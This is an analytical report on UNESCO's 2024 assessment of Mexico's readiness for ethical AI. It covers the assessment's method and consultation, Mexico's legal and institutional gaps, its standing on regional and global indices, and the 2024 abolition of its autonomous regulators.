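# UNESCO's Readiness Assessment of Mexico's Preparedness for Ethical AI

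## What the assessment is and how it was made

UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) is a country report on how well prepared Mexico is to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. It was requested by the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), an alliance of legislators, companies, academics and civil organisations based in the Mexican Senate. The research centre Centro-i para la Sociedad del Futuro applied UNESCO's assessment method. The report mainly concludes that Mexico was a Latin American pioneer of AI policy in 2018 but then lost momentum. By 2024 it had solid laws on privacy, transparency and human rights, but no national AI strategy and no clear division of responsibility for AI among its authorities.

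### The Recommendation and the Readiness Assessment Methodology

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation). This non-binding text sets out values and principles, such as human dignity, privacy and transparency, and the actions governments should take in policy areas such as gender and the environment. Because countries differ in how ready they are to implement it, paragraph 49 commits UNESCO to developing a method that interested states can use to assess their readiness.

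UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (RAM, 2023) contains the questionnaire and the instructions for filling it in. UNESCO's secretariat wrote a first draft, and more than 20 experts revised it in five sub-groups, one for each of the questionnaire's five dimensions. Each dimension has quantitative indicators, mostly figures from existing data sets, and qualitative questions about laws and policies.

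| Dimension | Example of a quantitative indicator | Example of a qualitative question |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Score on the Open Data Inventory | Does the country have a data protection law? |
| Sociocultural | Gender gap in internet use | Is there a policy on AI's environmental impact? |
| Scientific and educational | AI publications per capita | Do any courses cover both the technical and the ethical side of AI? |
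| Economic | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Technical and infrastructural | Average fixed broadband speed | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? |

Marcasur's *Guatemala outlines AI governance priorities in UNESCO readiness assessment* puts the number of indicators in the RAM at more than 200. Many of the qualitative questions have follow-ups, so it is not enough to answer that a law exists. The question about a national AI strategy has ten, including whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan, a body to lead it and provisions for monitoring. Countries without a strategy, such as Mexico at the time, must instead name the laws that affect AI indirectly, such as those on privacy or discrimination.

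An independent consultant or research organisation fills in the questionnaire, supported by a national team that should include officials, academics, civil society and business. The team can leave some questions unanswered as long as it covers every category. For many of the quantitative questions, UNESCO names the public data set that holds the answer, so much of the work is collecting figures that other bodies have produced. The country report must describe where the country stands on each dimension and what initiatives are under way. It must also include a roadmap, drawn up in consultation with the country, of the institutions to build or strengthen. A country can repeat the assessment later to track its progress.

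The RAM does not weight its indicators or combine them into an overall score, and UNESCO states that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other". It does allow comparisons between countries on specific topics, but these need care because a team may fill a gap with local data that do not fully match the international series. The RAM therefore cannot establish whether Mexico is more or less ready than, say, Brazil. The rankings in the Mexican assessment come from outside indices, chiefly the Latin American AI Index and the Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights, and reflect those indices' choices of what to count. Without an overall score, readers would also have to compare any second Mexican assessment with this one, answer by answer.

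### The work in Mexico

ANIA, led by Senator Alejandra Lagunes, presented itself in the Senate on 21 April 2023, and in June it asked UNESCO for technical support with a diagnosis of AI in Mexico. At an online forum, Lagunes said the aim of the diagnosis was to learn where Mexico stood and where it should concentrate, the news site Vocero reported. At the same forum Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, attributed Mexico's weak marks on vision and governance to the lack of a national strategy. The assessment's best-known finding was thus common knowledge before the work began, but the study could add detail and a plan.

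The public announcement followed in the Senate on 2 August 2023. Vocero's list of those present includes several senators, the chair of the lower house's science and technology committee, and the heads of two autonomous bodies, INAI (which oversaw transparency and personal data protection) and IFT (the telecommunications regulator), but no federal minister.

After an open call, the organisers held 18 round tables on six themes:

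- public policy and rights
- education and labour markets
- cybersecurity and risk management
- gender, inclusion and social responsibility
- infrastructure and data
- innovation and industry

According to UNESCO, more than 250 people and organisations contributed, including legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous bodies, academics, companies and civil organisations. A four-person team from Centro-i, with Elena Estavillo as lead expert, applied the method and prepared the diagnosis. ANIA's discussions also had a legislative purpose. Vocero described the conclusions of six working tables, which Lagunes presented, as an analysis of what a new AI law should contain. People who came to help write a law may well have stressed different issues from people answering a diagnostic questionnaire.

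Ramos, Lagunes and Estavillo presented the finished assessment in the Senate. According to UNESCO (2024), it was launched on 3 July 2024, about a year after ANIA's request, and the RAM had also guided ANIA's own proposal for a national AI agenda.

UNESCO says the recommendations draw on the conclusions of the round tables, the suggestions of experts and the views of Centro-i, but it does not identify which advice came from which source, so the round tables' influence on the text is hard to trace. One annex lists AI bills and related documents, and the other gives examples of programmes in science and technology education. Neither has a list of participants, a record of the discussions or a note on method, so readers cannot check how many of the 250 participants came from industry or whether anyone disagreed. UNESCO's *Chile* reports more about the consultation there, with a separate section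 on the concerns and priorities that people raised.

Another, more important difference is that in Chile UNESCO worked with the national government for a year, consulted more than 300 people, and wrote its advice for an update of the country's existing AI policy. The RAM's model work plan, which field offices may adapt, assumes similar government involvement. It includes high-level political support and a contact person from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, partly because the team may need data that government agencies hold.

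In Mexico the request came from ANIA, a Senate-based alliance. Federal officials sat at the round tables, but UNESCO's acknowledgements thank the Mexican government only for its support and participation in forums on AI ethics in Chile and Slovenia. A sponsor in Congress had some advantages, since legislators can turn advice into bills. But no ministry had asked for the assessment, so none had committed to acting on it, even though the executive would have to take the last and largest step UNESCO advised, a national strategy inside the National Development Plan. Near the end, UNESCO calls firm support from the federal administration one of the main challenges ahead. ANIA later counted the federal government's low participation among the structural obstacles to AI in Mexico, according to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals*.

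The assessment also carries a disclaimer that its ideas and opinions are those of its authors and do not commit UNESCO. The methodology has almost the same wording, so the disclaimer is standard rather than a sign of disagreement over Mexico. The recommendations are therefore expert opinion published by UNESCO, with a supportive foreword by Ramos. They create no obligation for Mexico beyond whatever weight the Recommendation itself has.

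### Mexico's AI policy from 2018 to 2023

UNESCO's account of Mexico's earlier record relies mainly on a 2020 article from the policy platform Apolitical. In 2018 the presidential office for the National Digital Strategy began work on an AI strategy. With the organisations CMinds and Oxford Insights, it produced a preparatory study, *Hacia una estrategia de inteligencia artificial en México*. In a bill that recounts the episode, the federal deputy Loyola (2023) lists the five areas the study covered: government and public services; data and digital infrastructure; research and development; skills and education; and ethics and regulation. On 30 April 2018 an interministerial commission on electronic government approved the creation of an AI subcommission.

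It is doubtful whether Mexico ever had a full AI strategy. Enrique Zapata, then the government's director-general of open data, presented one called IA-MX 2018 and said it put Mexico among the first ten countries with clear actions on AI. But Loyola treats the study as a starting point for designing a strategy, and UNESCO says it produced a list of policy recommendations.

In June 2018 Mexico led a UN forum on science and technology with Japan, and its delegation proposed what became resolution 73/17, which urged states to keep examining the effects of rapid technological change, including AI. Mexico also led the working group on emerging technologies in a network of Latin American and Caribbean digital governments. At home, IA2030.mx, a coalition of industry, academia and civil society, drew on more than 400 people to write a first national AI agenda. Mexico then joined the Global Partnership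 on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative that began in June 2020, and voted for the Recommendation in November 2021.

By then the domestic effort had stalled. UNESCO found no national AI plan in force and judged that countries at a similar level of development had moved ahead. International work continued. Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) include experts whom the Mexican government nominated to the Global Partnership's four working groups for terms between 2020 and 2024. UNESCO's historical account records the domestic halt but does not give a cause. This omission matters because anyone who advises a country to write a new strategy needs some idea of why the previous attempt did not last.

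### Four steps, beginning with a map

From the diagnosis UNESCO derives 24 main recommendations and places them in chronological order:

1. Map the AI ecosystem (one recommendation).
2. Integrate the legal framework (four), by finding out which existing rules already apply to AI and which need changing or adding.
3. Design the institutions (two), after comparing the costs and benefits of the possible arrangements.
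4. Issue the national AI strategy (17), with parts on cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and work, and infrastructure.

The map comes first because the measures affect one another. Two sensible reforms can cancel each other out, or one can set off a chain of unwanted effects. With Congress in mind, UNESCO warns that actors with different diagnoses and interests can push through legal changes that alter the system without moving it in the intended direction, and that adding the words "artificial intelligence" to an existing statute does not guarantee improvement. Recommendation 1.1 therefore calls for developing a mapping method, forming a working group that includes specialists in complex systems as well as the branches of government, business, academia and civil society, and designing ways to measure the ecosystem's performance. The later comparison of institutions is meant to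 be based on this map.

Centro-i drew a generic causal map as an example of the type. An arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A plus sign on the arrow means that the two move in the same direction, so that more of the first brings more of the second (and less brings less). A minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. UNESCO describes one chain in words, and in simplified form it runs:

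better governance → (+) ethical criteria in the development and validation of AI → (+) incentives → (+) ethical AI systems in the public interest → (+) competition, innovation and demand → (+) investment → (+) more such systems

Multiplying the signs along a path gives the effect of its first element on its last. All the signs here are positive, so better governance leads to more ethical AI. The final arrow leads back to an earlier element, forming a loop in which each round strengthens the next. UNESCO also expects better governance to reduce threats to privacy, so a path from governance to privacy threats must contain an odd number of minus signs.

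The exercise is useful because it opens each assumption to challenge. For example, if ethical requirements cost so much that small developers leave the market, the arrow from ethical systems to competition turns negative, and the circle slows growth instead of feeding it. The map can't show which version is true, because its signs give neither the size of an effect nor its delay. When a policy helps along one path and harms along another, only measurement can show the net result, and UNESCO leaves that to the working group.

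UNESCO calls for the immediate creation of a national strategy because AI is changing so fast, but it puts the strategy last, after a map that still needs a method. Recommendation 1.1 has no deadline, budget or lead agency. A government could easily skip it to save time, or use it as a reason to delay a strategy it is reluctant to create.

### The argument that regulation can raise innovation

UNESCO uses the same reasoning to answer the common objection that regulation must not hold back innovation. In its view, innovation comes from many activities in different sectors and markets, not from a single activity that a rule either frees or restrains. These activities can reinforce or block each other, so rules may reduce or increase innovation depending on how they are combined.

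UNESCO gives the example of firms that gain monopoly power without adequate regulation. Competition no longer presses them to invest and innovate, so less regulation results in less innovation. UNESCO adds that suitable rules can also give developers legal certainty and increase public trust in the technology. Participants in ANIA's round table on innovation and industry expressed similar views. According to Vocero, specialists there said regulation would not stop innovation, and speakers blamed a lack of both regulation and investment for abuses against users and obstacles to AI companies.

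The example is enough to refute the claim that regulation always slows innovation, but it does not show that AI regulation would speed up innovation in Mexico. The argument assumes that market power weakens the incentive to innovate, which economists have long disputed because a dominant firm may also have more profit to spend on research. The example is also about competition rules, while much of UNESCO's advice is about ethical criteria, risk management and legal liability, which impose different kinds of costs. Finally, the conclusion applies only to "appropriate" regulation, and that qualification comes close to assuming the result.

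UNESCO also contradicts itself about how far regulation can reach, writing in one passage that only some of the activities behind innovation can be regulated and a few pages later that all of them can. This matters for policy because activities that cannot be regulated could undo the effect of a well-designed combination of rules. UNESCO supports the argument with no estimate of compliance costs and no comparison of investment or new products before and after a rule took effect.

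## Findings and advice on law and institutions

In 2024 Mexico had strong general law on rights but almost nothing specific to AI. The Constitution and several statutes protected privacy, prohibited discrimination and guaranteed access to digital technology, and the Supreme Court placed human rights treaties above federal law. But UNESCO found no national AI strategy, no authority in charge of AI and no item for it in the federal budget. It concluded that without a strategy Mexico lacked the mechanisms to put its legal principles into practice.

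Responsibility for AI was divided among several bodies, none of which had a mandate to direct the others on it. A presidential office wrote the National Digital Strategy, an interministerial commission coordinated information technology within the executive, and standards authorities could issue technical norms. IFT could make rules or recommendations in its field, and INAI could do the same on personal data.

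UNESCO describes the National Digital Strategy for 2021–2024 as a set of guidelines for austerity and for using the government's computer equipment, with nothing on AI. Federal spending on digital equipment fell from 0.69% of programmable expenditure in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023, while demand for government services rose. In 2022, 20 of the 32 states had no digital policy of their own, and there was no national plan to improve public servants' digital skills.

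### Mexico's place in the indices

UNESCO illustrates the weakness with the 2023 edition of the Latin American AI Index (ILIA). Mexico scored 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a regional mean of 33.68, and 8.33 for strategy, against 35.41. The two scores are not independent. The first is a third of the second, which is consistent with it being an average of three indicators (strategy, public participation and dedicated institutions) with zeros for the last two. UNESCO helped produce the index, so the scores are weak outside evidence for its diagnosis.

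The remaining points fell to zero in later editions (ILIA, *México*, 2024; Soto, Durán and colleagues, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, 2026).

| Edition | Mexico's overall place | Mexico's score for vision and institutions | Regional mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5th | 2.78 | 33.68 |
| 2024 | 6th | 0 | 26.70 |
| 2025 | 8th | 0 | 37.51 |

Mexico's 2025 results are uneven. Soto and colleagues rank it third in the region for research, development and adoption, and fourth for enabling factors such as infrastructure and data, but 11th for governance, where it scored 36.75 points against a mean of 47.57. Within governance, Mexico scored above the regional mean on regulation (64.17 against 53.06) and international engagement (87.50 against 64.47), but its zero for vision and institutions lowered the total.

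In the newest edition of the index, from October 2026, Mexico stayed eighth with 52 points, according to El Imparcial's *México se posiciona en el octavo lugar de inteligencia artificial* (2026). TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that Chile led the 20 countries with 71.4, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. Mexico's rise from 47.03 points the year before may partly reflect changes in the index, which added a dimension on the cost of AI tools. The index's editors also revise old scores. They first published Mexico's 2024 total as 51.40, then changed it to 48.06 a year later. The finding that Mexico has no AI plan is out of date. The government had a Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial by September 2026, according to El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026).

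In the Government AI Readiness Index, Mexico came 22nd of 35 countries in 2017, when Oxford Insights covered only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2023 it came 68th of 193. Hiram Ponce, vice-president of the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence, told a forum in June 2025 that Mexico had dropped 46 places, which is misleading because the two rankings cover different sets of countries. His slides, *Estado actual de la Inteligencia Artificial en México* (Ponce, 2025), are on the federal science ministry's website, so the figure can be mistaken for the ministry's own.

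The subtraction of Mexico's 2017 rank from its 2023 rank is correct, but the two rankings cover different sets of countries, so the result is misleading. Mexico ranked above 13 of the 34 other countries (38%) in 2017 and above 125 of 192 (65%) in 2023. Treating that higher percentage as an improvement is just as misleading, because most of the added countries were poorer.

Among the 35 countries that formed the OECD in 2017, Mexico has fallen from 22nd to last. UNESCO reports that all 13 countries ranked below it in 2017, including Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Chile, had overtaken it by 2023, some by as much as 20 points. In the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank Mexico 77th of 195 governments, behind the other 34 countries in that group. The method has changed since 2017, so the comparison shows a fall in Mexico's relative position, not in its absolute readiness.

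UNESCO's report gives two different scores for the index's government pillar, which covers strategic vision, regulation and digital capacity inside the state. One page gives a score of 49.28 and a rank of 52nd out of 172 countries, with a footnote citing the 2017 edition. Two pages later, the score is 43.08, from the 2023 edition. The footnote must be wrong, because the 2017 edition covered only 35 countries. A ranking of 172 countries matches the 2020 edition. The 2023 scores for government (43.08), technology (39.55) and data and infrastructure (68.49) are consistent with Mexico's published total of 50.37, which is their average.

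The 2025 edition has six pillars instead of three, and Mexico again scores higher on rules than on direction. Iida and colleagues give it 67.64 for governance, above Chile's 53.54. For policy capacity, which covers a national vision and the resources behind it, Mexico scores only 35.00 and Chile 92.50. The OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index, which covers digital government in general, gives Mexico 0.51, down 0.03 from 2023 and below the average of 0.70.

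### Rights on paper and in practice

Mexico has separate data protection laws for private parties (2010) and public bodies (2017). Both let people see, correct and delete their data and object to its use. The rules also require organisations to collect no more data than they need. An impact assessment is required when intensive processing could affect human rights or daily life, a condition many AI systems would meet.

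UNESCO found that neither law had received a major update since 2010 to reflect technological change. (The date can only apply to the private-sector law, since the other did not yet exist.) INAI itself had publicly called for an update. The weaknesses that matter most for AI are:

- **Consent.** It can be tacit, so a person who does not object may count as having agreed. No specific duty requires companies to make consent informed or to offer a real alternative.
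- **Proof.** People can claim compensation for misuse of their data, but they must prove the misuse themselves. UNESCO says this discourages claims.
- **Compliance.** An INAI evaluation found that only about 30% of the public bodies it studied met their transparency duties under the data protection law.

The burden of proof is a particular problem with AI, because the company that runs a system usually holds the records that would show what it did with someone's data.

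The gap between law and practice is widest in access to information. The Center for Law and Democracy, which rates the text of access-to-information laws, ranked Mexico second of 138 countries, with 136 points out of 150. When INAI and its partners examined 1,365 public bodies in 2021, 76.3% published no open data, which is data that others can freely reuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the national average for open data was 0.16, and the federal government scored highest, at 0.46. A country can have a strong legal right to request documents even if its agencies publish little useful information without being asked.

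The right to request government information is still useful where the government uses AI. UNESCO suggests that people could use the transparency law to ask for a system's purpose, training data and algorithms, and the role its results play in decisions. Agencies may withhold information on grounds such as national security or privacy. The trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada also limits governments' power to demand disclosure of proprietary source code and algorithms. The treaty allows a regulator or court to require code for a specific investigation, but a citizen who wants to know why a purchased system refused a benefit has no such power.

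Mexico had no law providing for monitoring or redress specific to AI, so someone harmed by an AI system would have to use general civil or criminal liability, or the complaint procedure in data protection law if personal data were involved. The general route is slow and unreliable. The World Justice Project ranked Mexico's civil justice 131st of 142 countries in 2023, with a score of 0.37 out of 1, down from 0.44 in 2015. UNESCO calls the legal framework for due process solid but says poor people and groups with a history of discrimination lack access to justice. This considerably qualifies its praise for Mexico's rights law, because the same courts would have to enforce any new right to compensation for AI harms.

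The Supreme Court has held that freedom of expression does not protect hate speech, but there is no general procedure for reporting online hate speech and having it taken down. Congress introduced such a procedure for copyright holders in 2020 to comply with the trade agreement. The law also gives the authorities powers over broadcasts that violate audiences' rights, but only to protect children, and they have never used them.

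### Advice on the legal framework

UNESCO recommends that, after the inventory of existing rules (recommendation 2.1), lawmakers reinterpret provisions where they can and change the text only where strictly necessary, rather than write a complete new code. This reduces the risk of two statutes regulating the same conduct in different terms. This approach also depends on judges and officials who can see how an old rule applies to a new system, so recommendation 2.2 calls for making them aware of AI's implications.

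The detailed advice asks for more change than the principle suggests. It includes:

- updating both data protection laws, partly because AI can combine databases to identify people in supposedly anonymous data
- deciding how copyright applies to works used in training and to works made with AI
- harmonising legal definitions with international ones
- extending open data so that companies and public agencies can use it to train AI systems
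- setting out who is legally responsible at each stage of an AI system's life

UNESCO wants duties for those who supply, design, promote and use AI systems, and for those who process the data. Responsibility for harm can be hard to assign. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, the cause may be poor training data, a design fault, the hospital's settings or a doctor who ignored a warning, and different people control each of these. UNESCO does not say how courts should divide the damages, or whether the patient should still have to prove who was at fault.

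In Recommendation 2.3, UNESCO advises adopting rules that can change as quickly as the technology. One tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some requirements relaxed. Brazil set up the region's first dedicated AI sandbox and chose three companies for it in October 2025, according to Iida and colleagues. UNESCO also favours guidelines that authorities can revise one part at a time. It accepts industry self-regulation only within a framework of binding principles, obligations and legal consequences.

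Recommendation 2.4 is to regulate AI based on principles and risk, with more obligations for more dangerous uses. A program that helps decide who receives a public benefit, for example, would face many more duties than one that recommends films. Both this recommendation and 4.2.3, which explicitly refers to the European model, advise Mexico to consider banning the most dangerous systems but do not go as far as recommending a ban.

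UNESCO describes the European model imprecisely, as banning systems that create "high risks" to human rights. The European Union's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices that pose an "unacceptable" risk, such as harmful manipulation, while high-risk systems remain legal but must meet requirements. A Mexican legislator who followed UNESCO's wording literally could ban medical or recruitment software that Europe allows under conditions. UNESCO also does not discuss which European prohibitions would suit Mexico or who would enforce them.

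### Choosing an institution

UNESCO declines to pick an authority for AI. Under recommendation 3.1, the comparison of possible arrangements should cover:

- how many legal reforms each arrangement needs and how difficult they are
- how well it fits the intended regulation and policies
- how long the legal process would take
- how hard it would be to put into practice

These criteria favor different options. A coordinator inside the executive needs the fewest reforms and could start soonest, while a new body with constitutional autonomy needs a constitutional amendment but would be better placed to supervise the government's own use of AI. UNESCO does not weight the criteria, so analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

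The assessment does narrow the choice by recommending that any authority have technical and managerial autonomy and the power to issue general rules. Recommendation 3.2 adds governance in which other branches of the state, companies, academics and civil society take part in decisions. The authority would also have to coordinate with existing bodies: INAI on privacy, IFT and the competition authority COFECE on market concentration, the consumer agency on algorithmic transparency, and the electoral institute on disinformation.

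Including large AI companies in a governing body's decisions adds expertise, but it also gives the companies influence over the rules they must follow. UNESCO does not discuss this drawback of broad participation. Its advice mentions diversity of gender, age and profession in the governing bodies but includes no rule on conflicts of interest.

### The abolition of the autonomous bodies

A constitutional reform published on 20 December 2024, less than six months after the launch of the assessment, abolished INAI, IFT and COFECE along with several other autonomous bodies. They closed in stages during 2025, as new laws took effect and their successors began work. Soto and colleagues refer to all three as extinct.

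Their powers moved into the federal executive. The Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance took over data protection and, through its subordinate body Transparencia para el Pueblo, access to federal information. A Telecommunications Regulatory Commission replaced IFT, and a National Antimonopoly Commission replaced COFECE. The telecommunications commission belongs to the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones, a ministry-level agency that began work in January 2025 and runs digital government and telecommunications policy.

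The government defended the reform as a way to save money and end duplication between autonomous bodies and ministries. Critics objected that the executive would now supervise itself. The objection applies to AI because anyone who asks a ministry to explain an algorithm it uses, and is refused, must now appeal to an office under the same president. The argument about cost does not answer this, because INAI was kept separate so that it would be independent. The objection is weaker for telecommunications and competition, where the bodies mostly regulate companies and the law still grants the new commissions technical independence.

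Congress also replaced the data protection laws in March 2025. The new private-sector law lets people object to automated processing without human intervention when it has unwanted legal effects or significantly affects their interests. This follows part of UNESCO's advice to update the law for AI. But tacit consent, one of the main weaknesses UNESCO identified, remains the general rule.

UNESCO had counted as strengths the "resilience" of Mexico's autonomous bodies and a privacy and transparency system that INAI coordinated. Privacy and transparency rights remain in the Constitution and in statute, but INAI, the independent body that enforced them, no longer exists. INAI had also promoted the open-government survey that was to serve as the baseline for a new national open data policy, due for evaluation in 2025.

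The indices are slow to reflect such a loss. Soto and colleagues give Mexico 100 out of 100 for personal data regulation in the same country profile where they describe INAI as extinct. The regional mean of 68.42 matches the average if 13 of the 19 countries score 100 and the other six score zero. The indicator therefore seems to record whether a country has a data protection law, not who enforces it.

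The reform also changed the list of institutions that UNESCO wanted Mexico to compare.

| Option in the assessment | Position after the reform |
|---|---|
| A new specialised body, possibly with constitutional autonomy | Legally possible, but contrary to the direction of the reform |
| An existing body such as IFT | IFT no longer exists, and its successor is part of the executive |
| An interministerial commission that autonomous bodies could join | Possible, but without INAI, IFT or COFECE |
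| A consultative commission of government, business, academia and civil society | Still available |
| A coordinating body in the executive | The closest to the present structure |
| A combination of these | Possible with the options that remain |

President López Obrador sent Congress the proposal to abolish the autonomous bodies in February 2024, five months before UNESCO launched its report. The chapter on institutions still suggests IFT as a possible AI authority without mentioning the proposal. This omission weakens the advice, because UNESCO compared the candidates partly on how difficult legal reform would be and should also have considered whether they might be abolished.

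## Findings and advice on society, education, the economy and technology

When UNESCO assessed Mexico, most Mexicans were online and many expected AI to improve their lives, but the country had little ability to build its own AI systems. It spent half the regional average on research and had little public computing capacity. It also had no policy on AI's effects on jobs or the environment. Some of the assessment's figures are wrong, but most of UNESCO's conclusions hold.

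### Access, language and trust

In 2022, 83.8% of people aged six and over in cities used the internet, compared with 62.3% in rural areas, according to the national household survey that IFT published with the statistics institute, INEGI. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional sobre Disponibilidad y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información* (2026) shows that rural areas have since caught up considerably.

| Share of people who use the internet | 2022 | 2025 |
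|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged six and over | 78.6% | 86.1% |
| Urban | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| Rural | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Women | 78.1% | 85.6% |
| Men | 79.3% | 86.6% |

The gap between the shares of urban and rural people online fell from 21.5 percentage points to 13.7. More than half of the rural gain came in the last year, according to the yearly series in INEGI's *ENDUTIH 2025*. The poorest states still lag, with 71.2% of people online in Chiapas compared with 93.9% in Nuevo León.

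These figures count anyone who goes online at all, which is a low bar. In 2025, 97.3% of users connected with a smartphone and only 36.2% with a computer or tablet. The share of homes with a computer was 44.7%, almost the same as ten years earlier. A phone is enough for using a chatbot but is poorly suited to learning to program.

UNESCO gives two figures for the gender gap in internet access. The executive summary puts it at 20.8 percentage points, based on The Economist's Inclusive Internet Index, which ranks Mexico 77th of 100 countries for equality of access. The infrastructure chapter also gives the national survey's figure for 2022, which is 1.2 points. UNESCO says the index measures "meaningful" access but does not define the term, so readers cannot tell what the women in the larger gap lack. Mexican women are nearly as likely as men to go online, and the summary is misleading because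 it includes only the larger figure. The quality of women's access may still be lower. UNESCO cites a finding that 21% of women use the internet at work, 11 points fewer than men, although this may be partly because fewer women have paid jobs.

Language is another barrier. Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages, but their speakers rarely use them online, which leaves little text for training AI. Systems that learn from text therefore tend to work worse in these languages, and public services that use such systems may push speakers towards Spanish. Better internet connections alone will not solve this, because about 4.9 million speakers of indigenous languages were already online in 2025, making up 4.7% of internet users.

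Existing projects for indigenous languages are small. The national institute for indigenous languages worked with Google on Woolaroo, an app that covers languages including Maya and Tepehua, and students at the University of Chapingo built a learning app called Miyotl. UNESCO warns that companies could use indigenous art and languages to train AI without benefiting the communities they come from. More data would therefore help only if communities had some say over its use. Yet none of the 24 main recommendations mentions indigenous languages.

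In a survey that the polling company Ipsos published in January 2022, Mexicans were more optimistic about AI than people in most rich countries. Of the Mexican respondents, 74% said they understood AI well, 65% expected it to change their lives for the better, and 38% said that products with AI made them anxious. UNESCO suggests that people in middle-income countries may trust AI because they know less about its risks or have had less contact with its harms. The survey asked people how well they thought they understood AI but did not check what they knew, so it cannot test this. Another possible explanation is that Ipsos interviews people online, and its Mexican respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion today.

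UNESCO bases its advice on ethics and inclusion on the risk that AI will repeat old discrimination. When a system is trained on data from an unequal society, its decisions favour the same groups as before and become data for the next system. To break this cycle, UNESCO recommends including marginalised groups at every stage and training everyone who works on AI in bias, gender and human rights (recommendation 4.2.1). It also advises governments to assess their own systems with its Ethical Impact Assessment tool.

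Recommendation 4.2.2 calls for policies against digital violence and against the use of AI to sexualise women and girls. INEGI's *Módulo sobre Ciberacoso* (2026) estimates that 20.4% of internet users aged 12 and over experienced some form of online harassment in 2025 (21.5% of women and 19.2% of men). Because an insult and a sexual threat can both count as one case, the similar rates do not mean that women and men suffer similar harm.

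Ethics and inclusion is the only part of the proposed four-part strategy without a list of specific measures. Recommendations to study AI in political campaigns (4.2.4) and to use AI to improve access to public services (4.2.5) each get one line in a summary table. The second needs much more detail. In health care, for example, UNESCO found 65 separate electronic patient record systems in 2018 and no national system to connect them, so a diagnostic tool built for one hospital might not work in another.

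### Education, research and work

In 2021, 29% of primary schools had internet for teaching, compared with 54% of lower secondary and 44% of upper secondary schools. Computers were more common, and 47% of primary schools had them. Average schooling rose from 7.5 to 9.7 years over two decades.

Higher education was stronger, with about 25% of first-degree students taking science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), close to the OECD average. However, women made up only 32% of STEM graduates in 2023. The gap begins before university. Among 15-year-olds with top marks in science or mathematics in 2018, 27% of girls expected a career in science or engineering, compared with 43.2% of boys. Because the gap exists even among the best students, better teaching alone would not close it.

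UNESCO's figures for the supply of technicians are inconsistent. UNESCO reports 407,000 graduates of technical upper secondary courses in 2021–2022 and says that 124,000 of them, or 21%, studied subjects such as programming and computer support, but 124,000 is 30% of 407,000. It also gives the 55,000 graduates in fields such as electromechanics as 8% of the total instead of 13.5%. Either the percentages or the counts are wrong, but Mexico trains many computer technicians in both cases.

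Research spending is a more serious weakness. Mexico spent 0.28% of GDP on research and development in 2021, half the regional mean of 0.56% and about a tenth of the OECD's 2.72%. UNESCO also calls Mexico the Latin American leader in public research investment, with 5.318 billion dollars that year. That sum is inconsistent with the GDP share at market exchange rates, because 0.28% of Mexico's GDP of about 1.3 trillion dollars is roughly 3.6 billion for public and private research combined. The larger sum may be in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for Mexico's lower prices. The claim to regional leadership is therefore uncertain, but the low share of GDP justifies UNESCO's concern.

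Mexico produced 4,277 AI publications in 2022, about a tenth as many per person as Europe or the US. None of the papers accepted in 2023 by FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, came from an author or institution in Mexico, though one conference is limited evidence about a whole country. Some private universities included ethics or human rights in their AI engineering degrees, but the Instituto Politécnico Nacional (IPN), a large public institution, taught only technical subjects in its own.

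UNESCO found no strategy for the changes that AI may bring to the labour market, and little data to base one on. It estimates that 361,465 people worked as software and multimedia developers or analysts in 2023, 0.6% of the workforce. On LinkedIn, AI skills were about half as common as the OECD average, but that measure relies on what people write in their profiles and misses most manual and informal workers. UNESCO does not estimate how many Mexican jobs AI could change or replace.

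UNESCO's investment figures contradict each other. It reports 266 million dollars of venture capital for AI in 2022 and 150 million in 2023 up to September, but it assigns about 170 million of the 2023 money to food and drink alone, plus 30 million to support services and 2 million to education. The breakdown may cover a longer period, since 150 million in nine months is equivalent to 200 million a year. The figures still suggest that food and drink received most of the money, but its exact share and the size of the fall in investment from 2022 are unclear.

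UNESCO recommends a state policy on AI and work, backed by laws and funding and involving all levels of government (4.3.1). Students would take courses in social and emotional skills, and employees, including public servants, would get fast retraining (4.3.2). Schools would teach critical and systems thinking from primary school on, so that pupils learn to question the output of AI systems (4.3.4).

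Recommendation 4.3.3 extends training to informal workers and calls for labour rights in new forms of work. Training informal workers is essential in Mexico, where they make up more than half of the workforce, but it is the hardest part to carry out because many have no employer who could pay for a course or give them time off. UNESCO does not say who would run the programmes or what they would cost.

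UNESCO warns against giving new duties to schools that can barely teach the ordinary curriculum, and wants their technology needs met first. Seven in ten primary schools lacked internet for teaching in 2021, so meeting these needs first could delay lessons with AI tools for years. In the meantime, teachers can teach critical thinking without computers, for example by showing pupils how to check a claim or spot a biased sample.

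### Computing and its environmental cost

UNESCO reports that Mexico has one supercomputer, a figure it takes from the Latin American AI Index. The count depends on how large a machine must be to qualify. UNAM, the national university, allocates researchers time on its own supercomputer, Miztli. Vazquez (2026) reports in *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* that the country's largest machine now reaches about two petaflops, or two quadrillion calculations per second. The limited power of the largest machine matters more than the exact count, and it supports UNESCO's conclusion that capacity is limited.

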